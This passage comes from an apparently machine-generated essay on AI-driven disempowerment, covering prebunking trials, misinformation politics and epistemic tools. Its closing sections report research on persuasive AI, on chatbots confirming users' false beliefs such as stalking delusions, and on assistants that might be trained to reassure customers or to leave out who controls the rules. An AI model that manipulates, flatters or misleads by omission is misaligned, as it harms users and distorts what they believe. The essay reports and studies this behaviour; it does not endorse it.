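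AI may also make joining a crowd riskier. Granovetter assumes that a rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, but facial-recognition cameras could let police identify a whole crowd and make arrests later. In a 2023 study of China, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led police to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. That evidence predates today's AI systems, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on protest.

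### Changing what people expect of each other

People who want to start by improving public understanding usually want to explain AI's effects better. The Leipzig and Riyadh cases suggest that telling people what others already think may sometimes be more useful. Pollsters who ask whether people have lost influence over government and employers could also ask respondents to guess how many others would say yes. If most people had noticed the loss but thought few others had, publishing that result might do more to prompt collective action than another report on automation.

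It could also backfire. If 20% of people felt they had lost influence but the average guess was 40%, learning the true figure would make that 20% feel more alone. And Hong Kong shows that even encouraging news can persuade people that others will do the work.

Americans freely tell pollsters that they dislike AI, so fear is probably not what keeps most people quiet about it. Preference falsification seems more likely at work, where an employee may praise a new AI system because her manager chose it. A strike ballot deals with this well because workers can vote honestly in secret and then learn how many others voted the same way. The claims handlers could vote on whether to keep correcting the AI system's mistakes before any of them had to refuse.

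Nobody can plan when such knowledge will produce a movement, because people's thresholds for joining are hidden, sometimes even from themselves. But people can prepare a place to meet. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used payments to get some Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. This supports organizing as a way to build the habit of turning up, but not as a way to change beliefs.

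The Monday prayers in Leipzig continued for about seven years before the crowds came, and East Germany still needed its workers and soldiers then. The insurer may not need its claims handlers for that long, so the handlers would do better to hold the ballot now than to wait for anger to spread.

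## Whether media literacy and prebunking work at scale and last

A strike ballot can show the claims handlers what their colleagues think, but it won't help them judge the insurer's assurance that the new system is fairer to customers. Media literacy programmes try to teach that kind of judgement. So does prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a weakened example before they encounter it in use. Both usually help a little when researchers test people straight afterwards. The benefit of a short lesson or video fades within weeks, although a longer course in Indian schools kept most of its effect for four months. But these programmes mainly teach people to reject misleading claims, and people could lose influence to AI without anyone making such claims.

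### How a tip and a video work

A media literacy lesson gives people rules or habits for judging what they read. In April 2017, Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip told readers to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable are probably false. Readers can apply that rule quickly, without looking anything up. Other lessons teach "lateral reading", the fact-checker's habit of leaving a page to see what other sources say.

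Prebunking is usually modelled on vaccination. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five 90-second videos that researchers made with Google, each about one technique. The videos warn viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explain why the technique misleads, and show a harmless example of it. The video on emotional language changes "serious" to "horrific" in a made-up headline about an accident, which upsets the reader more without changing the facts. Viewers may later notice the same technique in a post about vaccines.

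The examples are fictitious and often funny, partly to avoid appearing biased in a field that politicians have attacked. Teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique also means nobody has to decide in advance which claims are false. But a claim that uses the technique can still be true, as when a post calls an accident horrific and it was. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulative posts in their tests were not always untrue.

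### The videos in the laboratory and on YouTube

In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten social media posts, about half of them manipulative and the rest neutral versions of similar posts. The prebunking videos improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would lift an average viewer above about 69% of people who had not watched. The effect on what people said they would share was smaller, ranging from 0.10 to 0.22 in the first five experiments, and for two of the videos it was not distinguishable from zero.

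The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which were shown to about 5.4 million people. Of these, 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds, at about five cents per view. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a single headline and had to name the technique it used. One headline presented better schools and action against street crime as the only two options, which is a false dichotomy because a government can do both.

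About half of the 22,632 people who answered a question had seen a video, and the rest were similar users who had not. Viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The video about false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one about emotional language (0.05).

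Even this small gain may overstate how well the videos work. Every test headline used the technique that the viewer had just learned about, so someone who now saw emotional language everywhere would have had a perfect score. The question also told people to look for a technique, which an ordinary feed does not do. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people who recognize a technique in a test may not notice it unprompted, and they found that inoculation had much less effect in a feed.

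### Better judgement or more suspicion

A programme can lower belief in false news by lowering belief in all news. To tell this apart from better judgement, researchers need to test people on true stories as well as false ones.

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) measured both in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They gave a random selection of people in the United States and India a version of Facebook's tips, then asked everyone in the study to rate the accuracy of real headlines. The table converts their results into a "hit" rate, which is how often people called false headlines inaccurate, and a "false alarm" rate, which is how often they called mainstream headlines inaccurate.

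| Group | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no tips | 68% | 43% | 0.64 |
| US, tips | 76% | 45% | 0.83 |
| US about three weeks later, no tips | 67% | 41% | 0.67 |
| US about three weeks later, tips | 71% | 43% | 0.73 |
| India online, no tips | 51% | 37% | 0.36 |
| India online, tips | 56% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Invented: US, if the tips had only raised suspicion | 76% | About 52% | 0.64 |

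The last column gives *d*′, a rough measure from signal detection theory of how well each group separates the two kinds of headline, regardless of its general level of suspicion. The formula is *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If people only become more suspicious, both rates rise and *d*′ stays the same, as in the last row.

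The American tips raised hits by much more than false alarms, so they improved people's judgement as well as making them more suspicious. After a median of 20 days, their effect on the gap between belief in mainstream and false headlines had shrunk to about a third of its original size. In the online Indian sample, the initial improvement was smaller and was no longer measurable at the follow-up.

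Guess and colleagues also had interviewers read the tips and headlines to people in a mostly rural part of northern India, where the tips had no measurable effect. Only 11% of that sample used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online Indian sample, so its members had little practice judging this kind of news. Many people also didn't absorb the tips, since only 66% of the Americans and 28% of the online Indians who received them could answer questions about them afterwards.

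Americans get most of their news from well-known mainstream outlets and have relatively few false stories to catch, so the gain looks even smaller in practice. Guess and colleagues estimate that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. They found no measurable change in visits to false news sites.

Researchers still disagree about whether prebunking improves judgement or only spreads suspicion. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, the dispute began in 2023, when Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that prebunking had made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Another team found the same pattern in new data the next year.

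Supporters of inoculation responded by combining 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They found that games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive, but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they all used fake stories that were unusually easy to spot, combining more of these experiments would not correct the problem.

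*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants: media literacy training and inoculation made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling which news was false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested a popular inoculation game with Indian headlines and found no sign that it helped players tell true news from false. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that media literacy tips made Americans doubt accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate news.

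Large comparisons are more favourable. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions in the same setting with 33,233 Americans, and a wide variety of the interventions improved discernment. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pools 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and also reports a general benefit.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure discernment. Many subtract the share of true stories people reject from the share of false stories they reject, and that difference can grow when people have only become more suspicious. Suppose a reader rejects 50% of false stories and 7% of true ones, a difference of 43 points. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 77% of false stories and 23% of true ones, the difference rises to 54 points, although *d*′, which measures discernment separately from suspicion, stays at 1.48. In June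 2025, Pfänder and Altay, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, still thought it unclear whether these programmes improve people's judgement or just make them more sceptical.

More suspicion would be a poor result, because people already err slightly toward it. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combines results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true headlines much more accurate than false ones, but were somewhat more likely to doubt a true headline than to believe a false one. The paper suggests that many people can spot false news but lack a reason to do so.

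One result in the 2025 analysis of 30 experiments supports this idea. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true claims from false ones without making them more suspicious. Political influence might work similarly, because someone whose vote or strike could change the outcome has more reason to get the facts right. That would strengthen the case for putting bargaining power first, but nobody seems to have tested whether giving people influence has the same effect as paying them.

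### How quickly people forget

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed people for about a month after three kinds of inoculation. The first was a text that warned of a misleading petition about climate science. The second was Bad News, the game Seabrooke and colleagues later tested, in which players spread fake news. The third was a version of the video about emotional language. Some people also received a reminder, or "booster", after eight or nine days. The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no inoculation.

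| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not reported for this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The game had the largest effect at first, but that effect also faded fastest. The video's initial effect was much smaller, and 78% of it remained after a month. That figure may be optimistic, because Maertens and colleagues also say in their discussion that the effects of video lost significance within two weeks.

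Boosters that showed the whole video again (0.25) or only repeated the warning about misinformation (0.26) did hardly better than no booster (0.23). A booster clip that reviewed how to spot emotional language reached 0.44, higher than the original effect.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that people stay protected mainly by remembering the lesson, and across their experiments memory predicted the results better than motivation. But repeating the video improved people's memory of it at least as much as the successful clip did, so memory can't explain why the clip worked so much better. Other researchers should replicate the clip's advantage before anyone builds a campaign on it. Nearly half of the participants in the text and game experiments had dropped out by the last test, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than the public.

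### A course in Bihar

Researchers had mostly tested short interventions, such as a four-minute video or a page of tips. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a trial of a school course, with about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. The state government officially offered the course. Students attended four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while those in the comparison villages took classes in conversational English.

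The course was about health misinformation, a serious problem there. In the comparison villages, 55% of students believed exorcism could cure a snake bite. Soon after the course, students who took it were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true information from false and deciding what to share. When the researchers surveyed 2,059 students again four months later, the effect on telling true from false was still 0.26 standard deviations.

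The second survey also included political news, which the classes had never covered. The effect on political news was 0.31, so students had learned more than the right answers about snake bites. Their parents had also become better at judging information.

This is the best evidence that the effects of such teaching can last. The result is more impressive because, according to Amar and colleagues, every earlier media literacy trial in poorer countries had found no effect. We can't tell from the trial whether the repetition, the teachers or the government's backing produced the effect. The course made boys more willing to act against misinformation, but it did not increase willingness among students overall. Amar and colleagues suggest that conservative gender norms held the girls back.

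Longer teaching may matter more than a better technique. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a nationally representative German trial of 2,666 adults, in which lessons in lateral reading and online search brought only small improvements, some indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

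### The arithmetic of a large campaign

A campaign's lasting effect depends on how many people it reaches, how much they gain initially, and how much of that gain they keep. The following figures are invented but loosely follow these trials. A view costs five cents, and 5 in every 100 viewers learn to spot a technique they would otherwise have missed. If the gain shrinks by 22% a month, about a fifth is left after six months. Monthly reminders keep 80% of the gain, but only 300,000 of the original viewers see them.

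| Campaign | Cost | People reached | Immediate gain | Share left after six months | People still helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | $50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| One video and five reminders | $125,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 38% on average | 19,000 |
| One video, shown to more people | $125,000 | 2,500,000 | 5% | 20% | 25,000 |
| School course | Depends on teachers' pay | 100,000 | 12% | 75% | 9,000 |

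On these figures, the campaign would do more good by spending the extra $75,000 on new viewers than on reminders, at least until it runs out of new viewers. The school course helps nearly as many people as the single video while reaching a tenth as many, though it would almost certainly cost more per person.

When and for how long people need the skill matters even more. If the organizers needed people to be alert for an election, they could show the single video in the final week and help almost 50,000 people for $50,000. Gradual disempowerment has no set date, so people would need the skill for years. That favours teaching it in schools, or sending regular reminders once most people have seen the first video.

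### Whether the skill fits the problem

Suppose the insurer truthfully announces that its AI system now settles nine in ten claims within an hour and makes fewer mistakes than its staff did. The announcement contains no emotional language and other sources confirm it, so a customer with excellent media literacy would rightly believe it.

The announcement leaves out that nobody at the company can now overturn a refusal, and that the remaining claims handlers could no longer disrupt the business by going on strike. To notice this, a reader would have to ask questions that the announcement doesn't prompt, then connect the answers with similar changes at other companies. None of these trials tested whether people can do that. Conversations with AI systems have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but these conversations also start from a claim that someone is mistaken about.

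Prebunking fits the politics around disempowerment better. The insurer might tell legislators that they must either drop the rule on human sign-off or face much higher premiums. This is a false dichotomy if the company could afford a few human reviewers. The video on false dichotomies was the more successful of the two on YouTube, and voters who recognized the technique might ask for a third option. They would still need to learn from another source what human reviewers cost.

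The same training could also make people dismiss accurate warnings. They might distrust a claims handler for calling the system's treatment of a dying customer "horrific" because the word is emotional, even though it may be accurate. General suspicion would do wider damage, because people have to rely on others for most of what they know about AI's effects. If most people had noticed a loss of influence but each thought few others had, a poll could correct that mistake only if they believed the results.

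A course about disempowerment could use the format of the Bihar classes with different content. Students might spend a week listing decisions machines made about their families, then try to find out who could reverse each one. To test whether the course worked, researchers could return months later, show students the insurer's truthful announcement, and ask what else they would want to know.

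## Whose understanding would have to improve, and who would decide

Someone has to choose the pupils for a school course on machine decisions, write the lessons and pay for them. Even if the lessons work and their effects last, it is unclear whether a society needs a better-informed public or only better-informed journalists and judges. People also disagree about what counts as losing influence. Anyone who settles these questions for the public gains some power over it.

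### Everyone or a few experts

Hadshar separates tools that need wide trust from tools that could help if only a few important people used them. Provenance tracing appears in both groups. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes it as software that lets readers trace a claim to its sources. A reader who taps on a statistic would see the article that quoted it, the study behind the article, and a reliability score for each. Hadshar thinks many of the benefits depend on the public trusting and using it. But academics, lawyers and economists could use it to give better advice even if nobody else used it. Automated searches of public records need fewer users still, because one journalist can inform a whole city.

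Forethought expects wide adoption to be difficult because most people won't care enough to seek these tools out. It points out that almost nobody looks at weather satellite data, yet many people get better forecasts because of it. But a forecaster has little to gain by hiding a storm, and the public would soon find out. An economist may work for a company that benefits when its customers stay uninformed, and those customers may not find out for years that something was hidden from them.

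Cost also favours experts. Forethought imagines a tool that flags misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads. At 30 pages an hour, a person reads about 600 sentences. If the tool makes five AI calls per sentence, of 1,000 tokens each (the word fragments that AI models process), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At 2025 prices, that cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. A law firm might pay this, but a claims handler probably wouldn't. Checking a single post cost only 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read the result. So until prices fall a lot, the public will benefit more from checks that many readers share than from personal assistants.

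If only a few people have good tools, they may prefer to keep it that way, Forethought warns in *The good, the bad and the ugly*. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) explains how their advantage could grow. People with the best tools could make better investments and political decisions, then use what they gained to stay ahead.

The insurer's contract talks show why it matters who has a forecasting tool. Suppose a system predicts that the company will need its claims handlers' corrections for only eight more months. If only the insurer has the forecast, it can drag out the talks for nine months and then refuse to sign. If the handlers have it too, they know they must threaten to stop work now. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but in the first it helps the company take away the handlers' influence.

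Hadshar briefly acknowledges that forecasting for elites has this "dual use" problem. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. The same reasoning applies to unions. Narrow adoption can help the public, but mainly when some users have a reason to share what they learn.

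### Beliefs with no single false claim

A vaccine campaign has a clear target. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project that studied how social media influencers spread misinformation about a vaccine that protects newborns from RSV, a respiratory virus. Suppose an influencer says the vaccine infects babies with RSV. That claim is false because the vaccine contains no live virus. Campaigners can measure how many parents believe the claim before and after hearing the correction.

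A campaign about disempowerment has no equivalent claim to correct. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through many small shifts, most of which may look harmless or even helpful. They also list how to tell AI that usefully assists people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. If researchers can't yet make that distinction, a campaign can't simply teach it to people.

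Suppose a city council lets an AI system decide 10,000 housing benefit applications a year. Applicants now wait a day instead of five weeks, and wrongful refusals fall from 400 to 250 a year. Caseworkers used to make about 300 exceptions a year, such as for a man who missed a deadline because he was in hospital, but the system makes none. To judge whether they have lost influence over the council, residents would need to know at least the following.

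| What residents would need to know | Where they might find out |
|---|---|
| Which decisions the system makes without a person | Council records |
| Who got exceptions before, and why | Former caseworkers, if nobody kept records |
| Whether someone who hears an appeal can overturn the system | Appeal rules and results |
| Whether councillors, officials or the supplier can change its rules | The supplier's contract, which may be confidential |
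| Whether the council could go back to human caseworkers | Staffing plans and budgets |
| Whether other services are changing in the same way | Many separate organizations |

If councillors control the rules, voters may have gained influence, because the system applies the council's policy exactly, whereas 80 caseworkers might each have interpreted it differently. Voters have probably lost influence if only the supplier understands the rules well enough to change them, even though the service is faster and more accurate.

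Residents who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about the exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues think human discretion helps keep governments responsive to human needs, and the man from the hospital would agree. A woman whose caseworker made exceptions only for people he liked might be glad if the exceptions ended.

Software may not settle such disagreements. Forethought notes that developers can score a forecasting tool against what later happens, but can't easily tell whether an explanation clarifies a concept or is merely satisfying. Angry residents might give excellent reviews to a tool that described them as "disempowered", whether or not the description was accurate.

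A campaign could avoid some of this difficulty by publishing answers to the questions in the table and letting residents draw their own conclusions. Someone would still have to choose the questions, but residents could add questions more easily than they could correct a misleading conclusion.

### How protecting people can weaken them

Governments have the money to run such campaigns and the legal power to make companies disclose information. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect culture can make people more dependent on the state. Suppose AI systems spread persuasive but harmful ideas, and citizens ask the government to regulate the systems' output. The government then has more power over how citizens understand the world, including the government itself. If AI has also made the government less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, the government has less reason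 to use this power in their interests.

Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who had relied on culture to keep the state in check now rely on the state to keep culture healthy. The same thing happens when a state distributes AI-generated wealth to people who have lost their wages. Giving citizens more power over the state is not enough either, because a government that follows public opinion more closely is more exposed to whatever is distorting that opinion.

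How much power the state gains depends on what the law lets it do. Requiring the council to publish its appeal results gives officials little control over what residents conclude, whereas letting a ministry remove "misleading" criticism of the benefits system would give them far more. Forethought's 2024 article makes a similar distinction about AI systems that state blatant falsehoods. A ban might help if courts applied it reasonably and only to extreme cases, but politicians could also use it to push their own agendas.

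### The American fight over misinformation research

Many American critics of misinformation research have a similar fear of official control. According to The Washington Times (2024), House investigators reported in February 2024 that the NSF had awarded nearly $40 million to develop AI tools that could censor information much faster than people could. One was WiseDex, for which the University of Michigan received $750,000. Hageman, a Republican member of Congress, argues in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* that AI could enable censorship on an unprecedented scale, and she has introduced a bill to prevent such censorship.

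Critics also objected to how researchers saw the people they wanted to help. An article on the House Judiciary Committee's website describes emails in which funded researchers wrote that the public was bad at recognizing falsehoods online, and that veterans and conservatives were worse at it than most people. Even if the researchers had evidence for this, a conservative veteran could reasonably wonder who would decide which of his beliefs needed correcting.

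On 18 April 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including some on misinformation. The agency explained in its *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) that it would not support work against misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative".

Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that about 430 grants worth $328 million were cancelled, most of them on subjects other than misinformation. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* confirms at least 25 cancelled misinformation grants, worth $24.5 million. Only about a fifth of the researchers its reporter contacted had replied, so he thought the real number was several times higher. One cancelled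 project was developing teaching materials about AI and had merely used the word "misinformation" in its summary.

Supporters of the research denied that it was censorship. In *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, a former NSF programme director argues that independent scientists had reviewed the projects, and that the projects helped people find reliable information without forcing anyone to believe anything. She thinks cancelling them was the real censorship. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025), Zoe Lofgren rejected the NSF director's suggestion that the changes reflected priorities set by Congress. Indicator found no sign that any project it reviewed had worked directly with a platform to remove posts.

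The two sides were partly talking about different grants. WiseDex was a tool for platforms, while many of the cancelled projects studied false beliefs or made tools for ordinary readers. The critics are right that when software finds misleading posts, a platform can delete them, whatever the software's inventors wanted. That is a reason to limit how platforms and officials use such software, but a weak reason to cancel a study of why people believe false claims.

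The government also targeted people who do this work. In 2025, the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom it considered complicit in censoring Americans. A coalition of researchers sued, and in July 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the policy (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers*, 2026). According to the legal blog internetcases, the court accepted that the policy was legitimate as applied to foreign officials who use state power. But it found that the government was probably also punishing private researchers for their views, which would violate the First Amendment.

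Critics can point to the European Commission as an example of such officials. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the Commission held more than 100 closed-door meetings with platforms and pressed them into changing their rules worldwide. So each side has accused a government of deciding what people may say or learn.

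Public teaching about disempowerment could be even easier to attack. A vaccine researcher accused of promoting a preferred narrative can point to clinical trials, while someone who teaches that AI is taking away people's influence has a contested theory and a good deal of indirect evidence. A government could cancel a teaching programme on those grounds, or because it didn't want people to learn about the subject.

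### Leaving the choice to users

Supporters of epistemic tools reply that the tools don't require an official body to decide what is true. Hadshar's developers can build them without any new law, and people can ignore the ones they dislike. But if few people seek these tools out, developers will want browsers and social media companies to switch them on by default. Users could still turn them off, but most would probably keep the company's default.

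Forethought's 2026 article recommends open systems that outsiders can audit. If a tool labelled a complaint about the benefits system misleading, critics could examine how it produced that label. Few residents could do this themselves, so most would need an auditor they trusted. Forethought suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money might focus on testing other people's tools, which could be cheaper than building their own.

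Competition could help when people don't trust the same auditor. Forethought's 2024 article proposes that groups with different politics verify AI systems or train their own truth-seeking ones. If a union's system and an employers' federation's system both reported that nobody at the council could overturn a refusal, residents would have good reason to believe it, though less if both systems had copied the same mistaken press release. Some people would also choose whichever system agreed with them.

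Users can also control the judgements themselves. On the social network X, readers write "community notes" on misleading posts, and a note appears only if enough people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought would like to extend this to the whole internet. Requiring agreement across the spectrum makes it hard for one party to take over the notes, but it also keeps out true statements that divide people. If 90% of left-wing readers and 20% of right-wing readers found a note about the council's system helpful, it probably wouldn't appear. Community notes should therefore work better for false claims about vaccines than for arguments about who has lost influence.

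### When tools are cheap and trust is scarce

In a 2026 article, Forethought expects the choice between tools to matter more as they become easier to build. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of AI models. By 2026, many useful tools were possible, and the larger obstacle was that few people had put serious work into building them. As AI takes over more of that work, Forethought expects three other obstacles to become more important: getting enough computing power, checking that a tool tracks the truth, and persuading people to adopt and trust the right one.

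Suppose 2% of the public install a tool and it helps half of them, or 1% of the public. Perfecting the tool would raise that to 2%, while getting 20% of the public to install the existing version would raise it to 10%. If AI makes the tool very easy to improve, developers will soon have made most of the possible improvements, and low adoption will be the main limit on how many people it helps.

Building things is getting easier for everybody, including people who want to mislead. This weakens Hadshar's argument that the work is unusually practical because people can simply build things. Forethought notes that a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organizations tend to have more of both. Computing power is more evenly available, so automating this work could remove some of their advantage.

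An early tool may also be hard to replace, because people adopt tools they trust, wide use builds further trust, and a commercial tool could recommend itself over its rivals. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in" but still favours getting good tools into use early, because some tool will get a head start anyway, and if cautious developers wait, it may be one made by careless developers.

In the city with the automated benefits system, the council already has that head start. It could add a free assistant to its website that explained each refusal clearly and accurately but never mentioned who wrote the rules. A tenants' group could build a better assistant in an afternoon, but persuading people to use it could take years.

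## Whether AI can help people see what AI is doing to their influence

Suppose a resident asks the council's assistant whether people like her have less say over housing benefit than they did before automation. A good answer would take weeks of reading contracts, appeal results and old minutes. Few residents would do that, but an AI system could do it in minutes. So people who want to know what AI is doing to their influence will often ask AI, and there is an argument that this defeats its own purpose:

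1. People depend on AI in too many small ways to keep track of them unaided.
2. The only practical way to keep track is to use AI.
3. If people rely on AI for this as well, they either become more dependent on it or accept a verdict they can't check.

The remedy would therefore deepen the problem or hide it.

Using a technology to study itself is often harmless. A phone can show its owner that she looks at it for five hours a day, a figure she can read in seconds and check roughly with a clock. The argument against using AI to study its own effects works only if people have no independent way to check its answers, or if they lose more independence by asking than the answer is worth. That might happen because the answers are wrong, because they push people towards someone else's opinion, or because people lose the skills to judge them. Effects like these are why Yang and colleagues fear for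 society's ability to reason together.

### Wrong answers

Many people already see AI as a way to check other sources. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* describes a poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to fact-check claims.

Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit tested seven AI services on questions that voters often type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong. They classify 5.9% as answers that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

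NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the method, saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the ranking may be out of date.

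Researchers could count these errors, and voters can check for them, because election offices publish the right answers. Residents who want to know whether they have lost influence have no such official source to check. Omissions are even harder to catch than errors. The States United Democracy Center found that AI answers about voting had become more accurate but were often incomplete and did not always direct voters to official sources. The council's assistant also gives incomplete answers, since it never mentions who wrote the rules.

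Looking up an AI system's sources may not help either. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The mistakes often came from websites that also seemed to be partly AI-generated. A voter who followed the link would have found the same mistake and might have taken it for confirmation.

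Still, AI should be compared with the sources people would otherwise use. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert thought a teacher would be delighted if students using a search engine did that well. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. So the errors are a good reason to check AI's answers, but they don't show that people would understand their situation better without AI.

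### Answers that change minds

An AI's answer can also move people towards an opinion that somebody else chose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 AI models. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. For example, a 51% gain would turn an 8-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale into a shift of about 12 points. Using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less.

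These methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments. Where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate, so people who judge an answer by how much evidence it seems to contain may be misled.

Hause Lin and colleagues found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These shifts were self-reported, and some may have faded before anyone voted, but few human campaigners could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions.

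In these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. Most people use chatbots that have no such instructions, and they rarely ask them how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and that requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. But a company could train an assistant to reassure customers about the company's service, and a customer who asked only how to appeal would have no reason to suspect this.

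Influence can also arise without anyone planning it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software.

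The table shows how often users' words suggested that the harm had actually happened. The last column comes from a separate sample of conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down.

| Harm | Example | Share of conversations | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that government agents are stalking the user | 0.048% | Better than average |
| Distorted value judgements | The user adopts Claude's verdict that a partner is "toxic" | None found | Worse than average |
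| Distorted actions | The user sends a message that Claude wrote, then regrets it | 0.018% | Worse than average |

People who regretted what they had done gave poor ratings, but people who had come to believe something false gave good ones, presumably because they didn't know it was false. This supports the claim that AI can hide a problem from the person who has it, and it means that a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to find such problems. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did little to favour or discourage disempowering answers.

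The study has a narrower subject than gradual disempowerment. A resident who knows exactly how little say she has over the council, but still acts on her own values, would not count as disempowered in the study. The results also come from one company's product, and many real cases of disempowerment would have left no trace in the conversation.

### Losing the knowledge to check

Accurate, impartial advice could still leave people less able to judge it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen.

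In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A tenant appealing a refusal of benefits, for example, has to know how the benefit rules work and which of them affect her. She learns about both as she works this out, and she may post a tip online that helps other tenants. She gains little from the tip, so she doesn't consider other tenants' needs when deciding how much to learn.

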